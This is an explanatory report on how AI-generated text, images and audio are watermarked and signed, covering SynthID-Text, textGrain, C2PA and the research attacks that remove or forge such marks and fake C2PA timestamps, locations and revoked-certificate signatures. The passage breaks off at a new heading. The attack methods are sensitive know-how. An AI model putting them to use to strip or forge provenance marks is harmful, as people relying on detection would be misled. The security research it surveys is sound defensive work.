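SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament. Suppose the model draws eight candidates for the next token using its normal probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The software uses the secret key and the four preceding tokens to give each candidate a value of 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random. The four winners go through a second round with new values, the remaining two go through a third, and the last one becomes the next token. The real system uses more rounds. Because every candidate is drawn from the model's normal probabilities, the winner is always a token the model might have chosen without the watermark.

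A detector checks a text by recalculating the value of each token. These values average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text, because watermarking favors tokens with higher values.

Dao and colleagues found few bad keys with a detector that averages the values. A second detector, which uses a trained scoring model, did much worse on unfamiliar material. It has no formula for the chance of a false positive, so engineers must set its threshold using samples of unmarked text. With a threshold set on web text, the detector worked well on similar text but wrongly flagged over a third of unmarked Python code with an average key. The researchers suspect that Google uses a version of this detector but could not confirm it.

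Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic's watermark for Claude is based on SynthID-Text and acts on "low-stakes" choices between words. Anthropic writes in *How Claude's text watermarking works* that it introduced the watermark to comply with EU law, and that the watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person or chat.

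### Short and predictable text

In the table above, the 50-token passage has the same share of green tokens as the original 200-token one, but its z is half as high because, for a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, however long it is. When a model is reproducing a famous quotation or completing "2 + 2 =", only one next token is correct, and the watermark cannot change it without introducing a mistake. In tournament sampling, all the candidates would be that same token.

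In a single tournament round between two candidates, the watermark signal weakens quickly as the next word becomes more predictable. The winner's value averages 0.75 if the candidates are different tokens and 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, if they are identical. When two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, so the overall average is 0.625. When one word has a 95% probability and the other 5%, the candidates differ only 9.5% of the time and the average is about 0.524. A detector would need about 28 times as many tokens of this second kind to reach the same confidence.

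OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026. In OpenAI's results, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where there is less freedom to choose words.

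textGrain also limits its own signal so that the model's answers stay varied. An older method, Gumbel-max, lets numbers derived from the key decide each token completely. On average over keys this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain that textGrain has an "entropy budget", which caps how much of the model's randomness the key can take over.

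In its basic form, textGrain is provably harder to detect than Gumbel-max when text is predictable. In an unedited passage of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, Gumbel-max can in principle be detected as long as the chance of a token other than the most likely one is above roughly 1 in 10,000 at each position. For textGrain, that chance has to be above roughly 1 in 100. The budget itself does not cause this weakness, because a toy scheme with the same budget remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not.

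### Undetectable watermarks

Someone who gave a green-list model the same prompt thousands of times might notice that it chose certain words too often. A cryptographically undetectable watermark prevents this. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one without the key with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, even after many prompts of the tester's choice. The mark therefore cannot noticeably reduce quality, because any efficient way of measuring the reduction would also detect the mark.

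Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a watermarking scheme for generated text in 2023. The model first writes normally until it has made enough unpredictable choices. The software then combines that opening stretch with a secret key to produce pseudorandom numbers, and uses them to choose the remaining tokens. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell these numbers from random ones. Because each answer starts differently, the numbers also differ, so repeated prompts still give varied answers. A detector with the key tries different stretches of the text as the starting point and checks whether the tokens that follow match the resulting numbers.

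An "undetectable" mark can still be easy to remove. If somebody edits the opening stretch, the detector can no longer reproduce the numbers. Very predictable text may also never contain enough unpredictable choices for the marking to begin.

### Who can run a detector

Most text watermarks use the same secret key to add and detect the mark, so publishing the key lets others forge the mark. OpenAI therefore runs the textGrain detector itself and gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Claude's detector was still in private preview on 6 November 2026, according to Timewell (2026), a Japanese website.

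Google lets anyone who signs in upload images, video or audio to its SynthID Detector, but keeps the decoder on its own servers. Attackers could still learn from the detector's results by submitting many slightly different files. Google limits the number of checks per day and forbids automated bulk checking. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys before a company opens a detector to the public.

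A company could also share its key with a regulator or another trusted organisation. Li Chen and Kim, who designed a text watermark, point out that their detector needs only the key and a hash function, not the language model, so a regulator could check thousands of documents on a laptop. But sharing the key also creates more copies that somebody could steal and use to forge watermarks.

In a publicly verifiable scheme, a private key would be used to add the mark, and anyone could check it with a public key without being able to forge it, as with a digital signature. Cryptographers have proposed doing this for text by embedding a signature in the choice of words. However, a signature of the kind often used in Content Credentials is 512 bits long, nearly four times SynthID-O's entire payload, and a single wrong bit makes it invalid. It is much easier to embed a short identifier and use it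 to look up a signed record stored elsewhere.

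## How easily are credentials and watermarks removed or copied?

Everyday handling can remove a Content Credential without any deliberate attack. The credential is stored in a part of the file that many programs don't support, and a program that opens a photograph and saves a new version usually writes only the parts it supports. A screenshot also loses the credential, because the phone saves the pixels on its screen as a new picture. The table shows how everyday handling affects a signed photograph.

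| What somebody does | What happens to the record | What a validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies or renames the file | It stays, because the file's contents don't change | A valid credential |
| Takes a screenshot | The new file never had it | No credential |
| Saves the picture again in a program without C2PA support | The program usually leaves it out | No credential |
| Does the same in a program that copies the manifest store across unread | It stays, but the image data under the hard binding have changed | A failed check |
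| Converts the JPEG to another format | The converter usually leaves it out, unless it supports C2PA | No credential |
| Prints the picture and photographs the print | The new file never had it | No credential, or a new one describing the second camera |

Audio files also lose metadata easily during ordinary processing, as Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*. Some services delete metadata on purpose, to make files smaller or to hide where a user took a photograph, and many social platforms drop credentials on upload. A validator cannot distinguish any of these losses from malicious removal. A watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the provenance record, but only if the watermark has survived.

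The hard binding makes it much harder to move a credential onto a different picture than to delete it.

### What the attacker has to work with

Removing a watermark takes more effort, because the attacker has to damage the mark without spoiling the picture or sound that contains it. The effort required depends on the attacker's access. *SweepMark* (2026), a paper on audio, distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has access to the watermarking software's inner workings. A query-based attacker can submit content to the encoder or the detector and see the result. A query-free attacker has only the marked content. Providers have most reason to worry about query-free attacks, because keeping the detector secret does not stop them.

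### Removing marks from pictures

A 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested image watermarks against attackers with limited knowledge. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, records 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The competition had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures. Teams in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the watermarks, while those in the "beige-box" track knew the methods but not the settings. The organisers set the detectors to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, then counted how many attacked pictures the detectors still flagged. They scored picture quality separately on eight measures.

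In the NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping image quality high. The winning team (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*) left 4.3% of the pictures flagged in the black-box track and 3.7% in the other track, where teams knew the watermarking method (about 13 and 11 out of 300). Knowing the method seems to have helped the winners very little, although the two tracks used different pictures.

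The winners still had to trade watermark removal against picture quality. An early version of their beige-box attack left only 2.3% of the pictures flagged. For one of the two watermarks in that track, it typically changed the pictures by about 20 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The final version halved that change to about 10 levels but left 3.7% flagged. In their published examples, the difference from the originals is hard to see.

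The black-box teams could submit pictures for scoring up to five times a day and learn which attempts had worked. Someone attacking a company's watermark gets such feedback only if they can use a detector. The beige-box watermarks were also variants of two academic methods, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, so the percentages do not apply directly to a commercial mark like SynthID. However, Google tested SynthID-O against everyday changes, not against 298 teams competing to remove the mark.

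Editing a picture with generative AI can remove its watermark even if nobody intends it to. A diffusion model redraws the picture, keeping the objects and layout but inventing much of the fine detail, which is where most watermarks are. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (Fu, Carter and colleagues, 2025) tested five watermarks on 1,000 pictures. After heavy compression, noise or blurring, the decoders still read the whole message in 70% to 100% of cases. After a diffusion model redrew the pictures, with no access to the watermarking software, they read it in 2% to 5% of cases for four of the watermarks and 12% for the fifth, VINE, which was designed to withstand such editing. When the attacker also had the decoder, the rate fell to zero for all five.

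These figures need some caution, because Fu and colleagues counted a message as lost if a single bit was wrong, whereas some detectors need only three-quarters of the bits to be right. Fu and colleagues add, however, that the wrong messages looked essentially random. They also report almost no loss of picture quality, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger changes that the competition winners measured. Still, generative editing is a recognised weakness of watermarks. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024), which introduced the VINE watermark, tested eleven watermarks against four kinds of generative editing. VINE did best, but its designers acknowledge that it is still limited when a model turns a picture into a video.

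Several attacks reported in 2026 need neither a detector nor a key. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark can destroy the first. The attack works better if the attacker knows which method made the original mark, and the paper found that a small classifier could identify the method from the picture alone. The marks therefore leave traces that software can easily recognise, even though people cannot see them.

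University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* announces a tool that can remove any AI image watermark, even if the attacker doesn't know the watermark's design or whether the picture has one. The claim that it works on any watermark seems too strong. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports a comparison on Tree-Ring marks in which a detector still found 18% of the marks after an improved version of the Waterloo attack, and 56% after a general-purpose image model had redrawn the pictures. *DeMark* (2026), which proposes a rival query-free attack, reports that the Waterloo method can take up to five minutes per picture and noticeably lowers the quality. These drawbacks matter mainly to an attacker with many pictures to disguise.

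### Removing marks from sound and text

Wen and colleagues rebuilt nine audio watermarking methods and tried 22 kinds of attack on more than 200,000 marked recordings. Their attacker had no access to the watermarking software, only a set of marked recordings and sometimes a few unmarked ones. None of the methods withstood every attack. After one common type of sound edit, every decoder got fewer than 60% of the bits right, compared with 50% for guessing. The edited recordings still scored at least 4 on a five-point scale of perceived quality. The toughest method, Timbre, withstood all the other direct edits and often kept 75% or more of its bits.

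Playing a marked recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again reduced seven of the nine methods to near chance, even at close range, though the researchers used only five recordings per method for this test. Having an AI model imitate the voice reduced quality more, and even the best such model lowered the average score from 4.87 to about 4. Attackers have since improved. *Learning to Evade* (2026) adapts its attacks to the watermark, and the defenders detected none of the recordings from its removal tests.

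An attacker can rewrite every sentence of a text and keep its meaning. Young and colleagues consider all text watermarks vulnerable to such paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool. For a simpler kind of rewriting, Rijo's article on OpenAI's textGrain reports that detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

Google's Gemini chatbot does not reveal detection scores, so *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested the robustness of SynthID-Text on an open-source version that does. *Vaporizer* (2026) measured how SynthID-Text's detection and text quality changed as more words were swapped, deleted or replaced. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that detecting the watermark by averaging the tournament values becomes unreliable as the number of rounds grows. They report that an attack based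 on this weakness breaks the watermark completely and needs no inside knowledge. Their proof concerns the averaging detector, so it does not establish how well the trained detector would do.

### The impossibility argument

All of these attacks work against particular watermarks, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that any design has limits. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content significantly worse, and prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

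First, the attacker can judge how good a response to a prompt is, at least up to the standard of the watermarked model. They don't have to preserve the original meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade.

Second, the attacker can make small random changes, and a fixed share of them, even if that share is tiny, does not lower the quality. Enough of these changes can turn any good response into any other, and the result eventually no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians call this a random walk that "mixes".

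The conclusion follows in a few steps. The attacker keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good responses. The attacker never had the secret key, so this draw has nothing to do with the key. But a detector flags text unrelated to its key only at its false-positive rate, which providers keep low. Therefore:

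```
P(the detector finds no mark) ≥ (1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)
```

Here ε_pos is the false-positive rate, and ε_dist measures how far the text is from a truly random draw. The attacker can make ε_dist as small as they like by taking more steps. If both are 1%, the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. The basic version of the theorem guarantees only about half that rate, because it assumes free movement only among responses of at least median quality, and about half of starting texts fall below the median.

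The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one good response, but watermarking also fails in that case because it requires a choice among many acceptable responses. An attacker can use those same alternatives to evade the watermark.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks, using 200-token news passages. The average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the level at which a detector would flag 5% of unmarked text. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals by an average of less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only the passages on which the attack had succeeded. A smaller test on two image watermarks gave similar results.

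The theorem does not rule out "weak" watermarks, which have to survive only a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues think these are still useful for keeping AI text out of training data, or for making cheating and misinformation less convenient. The theorem also gives no practical limit on how many steps the attacker needs.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. To see whether the walk removes all trace of its starting point, they gave AI models an attacked text and two possible originals. The models picked the right original in all 4,555 tests, some after as many as 1,000 changes, though the hardest cases needed a stronger model. The best automated judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgements, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The attacks erased the watermark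 26% of the time, and about 10% of the time once people had excluded the texts that had got worse.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because an essay can lose most of the word choices that carried the watermark and still be easy to trace to its original by its topic and outline. The low success rates are better evidence that random small changes are an inefficient way to remove a text watermark. They do not show that other attacks would do equally badly, and Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to get easier as AI models become better judges.

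### Proofs of robustness to limited edits

Some watermarks, such as Unigram, a variant of the green-list method, come with a proof that they survive a limited number of edits. The 200-token passage from earlier has 80 green tokens, where chance would give 50. With a cut-off of 2.4, the detector needs to find at least 65. If the green list is the same throughout the text, replacing one token can lose at most one green token, so any 15 replacements leave at least 65 and the watermark is still detected.

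The guarantee is weaker if the list depends on earlier tokens. If it depends on one preceding token, a replacement affects up to two positions, and the passage is certain to survive only seven replacements. If it depends on four, the passage is certain to survive only three. In practice the passage would usually survive more, because few edits do the maximum damage.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the guarantee covers every text within 15 replacements of the original, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker can make as many changes as necessary and ends up far outside that range. Unigram was one of the three watermarks they removed, and its z-score fell from 8.2 to 1.5. The guarantee holds if a student swaps a dozen words, but probably not if a paraphrasing tool rewrites every sentence.

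Some watermarks mark the meaning of a text instead of its individual words. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that these schemes survive paraphrasing better but need more computing to generate the text. The theorem still applies to them, because the attacker it assumes can change the meaning too.

### Forged watermarks

An attacker may instead forge a provider's watermark on content the provider's system never made. A forged watermark can help discredit a genuine recording, or lead to a student being accused of using AI for an essay they wrote themselves.

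Forgery can do more harm than removal because people have more reason to trust a positive result than a negative one. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 pictures were AI-made, and a detector found marks in 200 of those 500 and in none of the real photographs. If attackers remove 50 of the marks, the remaining 150 positive results are still correct, and the chance that an unflagged picture is AI-made rises only from 37.5% to about 41%. If they instead forge marks on 50 real photographs, the detector flags 250 pictures, and one in five of those is real. Anyone who learns of the forgeries then has reason to doubt the 200 correct results too.

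The survey cites work by Pang and colleagues, who argue that a watermark designed to survive edits is inherently open to forgery. Somebody can take a marked answer, change a word or two so that it gives dangerous advice, and present it as the provider's own output. If the watermark is certain to survive 15 replacements, it will survive these. The detector would correctly attribute most of the text to the model, but the provider could still be blamed for the altered advice.

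Forging a watermark appears to be harder than removing one, at least for some kinds of forgery. *Learning to Evade* tested attacks that removed an audio watermark, added one to an unmarked recording, or replaced a watermark's message with another. Removal worked best, and replacement was the most difficult. But even when attackers added a watermark or replaced its message, the defenders usually detected less than 10% of the attacked recordings.

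Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reports that a software developer claimed to have shown how to strip Google's SynthID watermark from AI images and insert it into other pictures. Google says the claim is untrue, and Weatherbed's own verdict is "Kind of, but not really".

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines a public watermark as unforgeable if a forger has almost no chance of producing content that passes the detector, apart from permitted variations on what the provider marked. This must hold even if the forger has the public key and can ask the provider to mark any content they like. The paper proves that such a scheme exists if certain components do, including a method of summarising content that gives stable results when the content is edited. The watermark must also be able to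 hold both the summary and a digital signature. Even then, an edit that reverses the meaning would not count as forgery if it fell within the permitted variations.

### What a public detector gives away

A watermark detector that anyone can use lets an attacker see which changes weaken a watermark or, to forge one, which changes trigger the detector. Young and colleagues call this an "oracle attack".

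A watermark detector helps attackers more if it reports a confidence score instead of only yes or no. *HarmonicAttack* (2025), another paper on audio, explains that some removal attacks use this score to tailor the changes to each recording. If a change lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8, the attacker knows it is helping, whereas a yes-or-no detector would still report a watermark.

Providers limit what their watermark detectors reveal to outsiders. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* found in 2025 that Google's detectors returned only a yes-or-no result, without a confidence score. Google's newer public detector reveals more about audio and video by locating the marked segments. It also limits daily checks, but an attacker with many accounts could presumably get around that.

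Using several watermarks or separate keys, as Young and colleagues suggest, would address the problem differently. If the public detector reads only one of two marks, an attacker who has removed that one cannot tell whether the other remains. The provider could reserve the second detector for investigators. This would not stop query-free attacks, but those attackers would not know whether they had succeeded.

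Keeping the detector private, as OpenAI does with textGrain, denies attackers this feedback, but it also leaves readers with no way to check suspicious text.

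## Does the C2PA specification deliver the integrity it claims?

C2PA is supposed to let people detect changes to a signed file and to its record. In April 2026, eleven researchers published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, and revised the full study in June. They call C2PA a promising idea but conclude that it fails to meet its own security goals, and that people should not yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Nine of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The other two are Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency and Neal Krawetz, who runs a photo-analysis service and has examined C2PA since 2021.

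The team studied the specification, starting with version 2.2, and ran signed files through several widely used validators. They also reviewed an early version of the Conformance Program and took pictures with a Google Pixel 10, which C2PA listed as a conforming product at the highest assurance level.

### What a formal analysis of a protocol does

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Ordinary testing tries some files and some attacks, whereas a formal-methods analysis looks for every sequence of events the rules allow. The analyst first describes what each participant sends, receives and checks. In C2PA, the participants are the signing software, the timestamping service and the validator. The analyst usually assumes that an attacker cannot break the cryptography but can read, copy, block and rearrange anything the participants send each other.

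The UMBC team then used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, software that starts from an outcome, such as a validator accepting a record, and works out the histories that could have led to it. If in every such history the signer signed the same values that the validator accepted, the two "agree" on those values. A single history in which the values differ reveals a gap in the rules, even if nobody has exploited it yet.

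UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* set out to find such weaknesses before they reached products. Its members had already modelled several other protocols, including TLS, which protects web connections.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which Golaszewski and Krawetz presented in February 2026, reports that C2PA signers and validators agree strongly on a record's assertions but not on its trusted timestamp. An attacker without the signer's key therefore cannot change an assertion such as "captured by a camera", but can change the date that a validator displays.

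A model like this covers only what the analyst puts into it. It does not reveal programming mistakes in a particular validator, for instance, so the researchers also had to test real products.

### Two goals C2PA claims and three the researchers add

According to the study, the C2PA specification makes only two security claims. The study adds three goals that it describes as essential for any provenance system.

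| Goal | What it requires | Who set it | Main reason C2PA misses it, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators can detect tampering with the Content Credential | C2PA | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range | C2PA | Validators may accept revoked certificates |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing software and the validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers | Somebody can replace the timestamp |
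| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The researchers | Records lack a version number, and the rules are too lenient |
| Strong file integrity | Validators can detect a change to any bit of the file, including ordinary metadata | The researchers | The hash does not cover the exclusion range |

C2PA could fairly object that it never promised the last three. That objection is weakest for strong file integrity, because C2PA's explainer gives the impression that the hard binding protects the whole file.

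### Timestamps that somebody can replace

The camera signs a picture before it requests the timestamp, so the signature does not cover the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. When the researchers changed one picture's timestamp, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. They also found that validators may accept conflicting timestamps.

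Both the signature scheme and the timestamp standard, RFC 3161, are in wide use. The weakness comes from how C2PA combines them.

An attacker who replaces a timestamp can make a record look newer than it is, but not older, because an honest timestamp authority only stamps the present time. Suppose somebody gives the press photograph from 4 May 2026 a stamp from June. The stamp is correct, since the signature did exist by June, but a viewer who takes it for the date of signing may conclude that the picture doesn't show the May demonstration. Replacing a timestamp is therefore more useful for casting doubt on a genuine photograph than for passing off a fake.

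One proposal is for assertions to include timestamped evidence of when the content was created or signed. The signature covers the assertions, so a validator would detect it if someone replaced them.

### Changes that the hash does not cover

The specification lets signers exclude ordinary metadata from the hash, partly so that people can remove private details, such as a location, after taking a picture. This also lets anyone change those details undetected.

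The Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's GPS position in the exclusion range, which the signature does not cover. The UMBC team changed the position in one such picture and opened it in Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, which did not detect the change and displayed the false location. A picture taken in one city could therefore carry a valid signature and appear to come from another. Viewers see the signature and the location on the same screen and have no easy way to know that the location is unsigned.

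The researchers propose protecting the whole file and handling redactions with additional signatures, so that removing a location would leave a signed trace. They also want validators to cover metadata outside the C2PA record.

In the Pixel example, someone alters a file after the camera has signed it, but the signer can also be the attacker. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) photographed a lottery ticket and attached a valid signature and a genuine trusted timestamp from a few hours before the EuroMillions draw on 28 August 2026. After the draw, he edited the picture to show the winning numbers. The signature and timestamp still passed verification because he had set the exclusion range so that the hash did not cover the picture. None of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual.

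This has a different cause from the timestamp flaw in the UMBC study, and the opposite effect. Buchanan changed the picture but kept the timestamp, so the content looked older than it was. A false early date can be more valuable than a false late one because it can make someone appear to have predicted an event or had an idea first.

Buchanan had shown in August that a compromised phone would sign anything he chose, so a dishonest signer is a realistic threat. The weakness was also already known. Buchanan notes that the specification warns about exclusions, and Krawetz had put large exclusion ranges on a public list of C2PA flaws in June 2025.

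Version 2.3 of the specification limits what the manifest store's exclusion range may contain. If the tools Buchanan tried had enforced that limit, they would probably have rejected his picture. His demonstration may therefore be evidence of validators failing to follow the specification as much as of a weakness in the specification itself.

Buchanan first meant to recommend abolishing exclusions from the hash, but some file formats need them. In a PNG image, for example, each block has its own checksum, a short number for catching accidental errors. Adding the signature to a block changes that block's checksum, so the signature cannot also cover the checksum. Rejecting files in which the hash covers nothing would be easy, but deciding whether a small exclusion is harmless would be harder, because a few bytes in the wrong place can change how the whole picture looks. He instead proposes that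 C2PA list the parts that signers may exclude in each format and require validators to enforce the list. That seems more practical than hashing every byte, and it would largely serve the UMBC team's goal of strong file integrity.

### Revoked certificates that still pass

Someone who steals a signing key can impersonate its owner until the certificate is revoked, and even afterwards if the validator doesn't check for revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that many conforming validators don't check revocation properly and that some accept certificates already known to be compromised.

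The researchers tested validators on an AI-generated picture that a photographer had got a Nikon Z6 III to sign. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

The study's verdict depends mostly on this flaw, the only one in the April summary that the researchers say defeats all five goals. In February, Golaszewski and Krawetz said that C2PA achieved its "limited goal" of making assertions tamper-evident. In April, the team wrote that C2PA achieves none of its claimed goals. The difference seems to come from how the two assessments treat stolen keys. In the formal model, nobody but the key's holder can change the assertions undetected while the key is secret. A thief who gets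 the key can sign anything, and a conforming validator may accept the result even after the certificate is revoked.

The study shows that a validator can conform to C2PA even if it ignores public evidence that a signer's key is no longer safe. It does not show that an outsider can rewrite an ordinary signed record, so the verdict is narrower than it first appears.

### Revocation and privacy

C2PA made revocation checks optional because an online query can reveal which file somebody is viewing. It allows only Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) queries, each of which identifies one certificate to the certificate authority. If that certificate belongs to a dissident's camera, a government with access to the authority's records could learn who had opened the dissident's photographs.

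This is not a side issue for C2PA. C2PA lists privacy and human rights alongside security among the requirements that its specifications should meet.

The UMBC team argues that C2PA chose the wrong remedy. The specification forbids certificate revocation lists, which would reveal much less. The authority publishes a list of all the certificates it has revoked, and the validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate on the user's own device. The authority learns that somebody downloaded the list, but not which certificate was being checked. The team would make revocation checks compulsory and use lists or another method that protects privacy.

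Revocation lists also have drawbacks, but these look manageable for C2PA. At roughly 40 bytes an entry, a list of 10,000 revoked certificates would take up about 400 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs. A validator that downloaded a new list once a week might accept a stolen key for up to a week after its revocation, which is still much better than never checking.

C2PA also lets signing software save the certificate's status in the file, so the viewer's software doesn't have to look it up elsewhere. This does little to stop someone who signs with a stolen key, because they have no reason to include a status showing that the certificate has been revoked, and the file can pass without one.

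Revocation lists would protect viewers' privacy but not signers'. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) explains that a certificate authority can always recognise an X.509 certificate it issued, and C2PA supports only X.509 certificates for signing claims. In one example, a whistleblower records incriminating conversations on a phone and signs them with a company identity. The signature may convince a journalist that the recording comes from inside the company, but the employer that issued the identity can also trace it.

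A web security failure in October 2026 shows why it matters to be able to withdraw trust quickly. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) reported that he had worked out several private keys of the Indian certificate authority eMudhra, one of which was the number 4. Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that eight of the company's certificates had weak keys, which could have let attackers impersonate websites. Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked the certificates, and eMudhra left the website certificate business.

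"C2PA's eMudhra Moment", which Buchanan published nine days after Helme's post, describes attackers who take over a phone and obtain valid signatures for manipulated pictures. C2PA can drop a certificate authority from its trust list, much as browser makers blocked eMudhra. But if the problem is one phone or one model of camera, dropping the authority would also affect every honest user with a certificate from it. Revoking only the affected certificates is more precise, but it works only if validators check whether a certificate has been revoked.

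### Validators that disagree

The UMBC team also found contradictory results for files other than the Nikon picture. One tool could report an image as valid while another reported it as invalid, and results could also conflict on whether AI had generated the image. A newspaper and a reader who checked the same photograph with different tools might reach opposite conclusions, each with good reason.

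Some disagreement is unavoidable when validators use different trust lists, as they did while C2PA was replacing its interim list. The researchers' goal of validator consistency allows for this by covering only validators that use the same trust lists and specification version. They trace the remaining differences to several causes. A record does not state which version of the specification its signer followed, so a validator may judge it by the wrong rules. Validators may also ignore malformed fields, and some files do not clearly identify the active manifest.

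Each optional step in a security check can lead two programs to different results. Software makers still have a reason to be lenient, since users tend to blame a program that rejects a file over a harmless formatting mistake. The researchers want C2PA to require consistent results from validators. The easiest part would be adding a version number to every record.

### Records that expire

Some signed media become impossible to verify within months, partly because certificates expire. One of the researchers' examples is an image from a C2PA pilot by the Arizona Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections. The image passed verification in January 2025. A year later it failed in both Verify and Adobe's Inspect tool, although nobody had changed the file.

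US federal law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a record that fails after a year loses its value as evidence ten months before that period ends. The researchers also cite a 25-month requirement for some financial records and a two-year one for political advertisements. A failed check does not mean the image is false, but an opponent in a dispute could easily present it that way.

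Under C2PA's rules, a trusted timestamp should keep a record valid after its certificate expires, as long as the timestamp was added before then. However, the specification only recommends timestamps. Requiring them for official records would address much of the problem, but those records would then depend more on the part of the design that the UMBC team found easiest to replace. The requirement should therefore come with a fix for that weakness.

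### What certification checks

Few users can judge whether a validator follows a long specification, so C2PA created the Conformance Program to check this for them. The abstract of the full study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, states that the programme certified products "without technical review or defined requirements". In their summary, the researchers explain that certification relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators.

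The criticism applies to version 0.1 of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since. But the consequences were still visible in 2026, when conforming validators disagreed about the Nikon picture and missed the false GPS location.

The researchers recommend independent security audits of certified products. Audits would help with validators that break the rules but not with weaknesses in the rules themselves. The team confirmed that the Pixel 10 complied with the specification, but the phone still left a photograph's location unprotected.

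### Flaws in the reference software

A sound specification and a strict audit would still leave room for mistakes in code. Many products implement C2PA with open-source libraries that Adobe maintains under the Content Authenticity Initiative. Over six months in 2026, Adobe disclosed more than 100 vulnerabilities in these libraries, which are listed in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Some of these flaws could let an attacker crash a program or read and write files on the user's computer, a risk that arises because validators have to open files from untrusted sources. The most relevant flaws here bypass the signature check, so an affected validator may accept a record that it should reject under the specification.

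The number of published flaws alone is a poor measure of how safe the software is. Widely used code attracts more scrutiny, and a company that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither. Disclosure also doesn't mean anyone used the flaws in an attack. The larger concern is how many products depend on the same code. If two validators share a library, they may share its mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

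### What C2PA and Google have changed

The UMBC team reports that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro both adopted some of its suggestions. One of Google's changes may have concerned metadata, because the February presentation criticised the "initial" Pixel 10 software for leaving important metadata out of its claims. But the April summary still uses a Pixel 10 Pro picture to show that somebody can change the location unnoticed, so any such change either didn't cover location or came after that picture was taken. Version 2.4, which C2PA published in April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns.

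The study was last revised four months before version 2.5 appeared on 9 October 2026, so we cannot tell from its findings whether that version is any better. Buchanan published his demonstration only a week before the release. Even after new rules are published, users don't benefit until companies update their validators. Cameras and phones have also signed pictures under the older rules, and nobody can now extend those signatures to the parts they missed.

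## Can a camera prove that a photograph is real?

C2PA's rules protect a picture only from the moment the software signs it. They cannot ensure that the data came through the lens. Somebody who wants a valid record for a false picture can therefore try to get the picture into the camera, or in front of it, before the signing, without breaking the cryptography. Nikon, Google and Apple have each tried to prevent this with a different design, and outsiders have already got past two of the three designs.

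### The chain from the lens to the certificate

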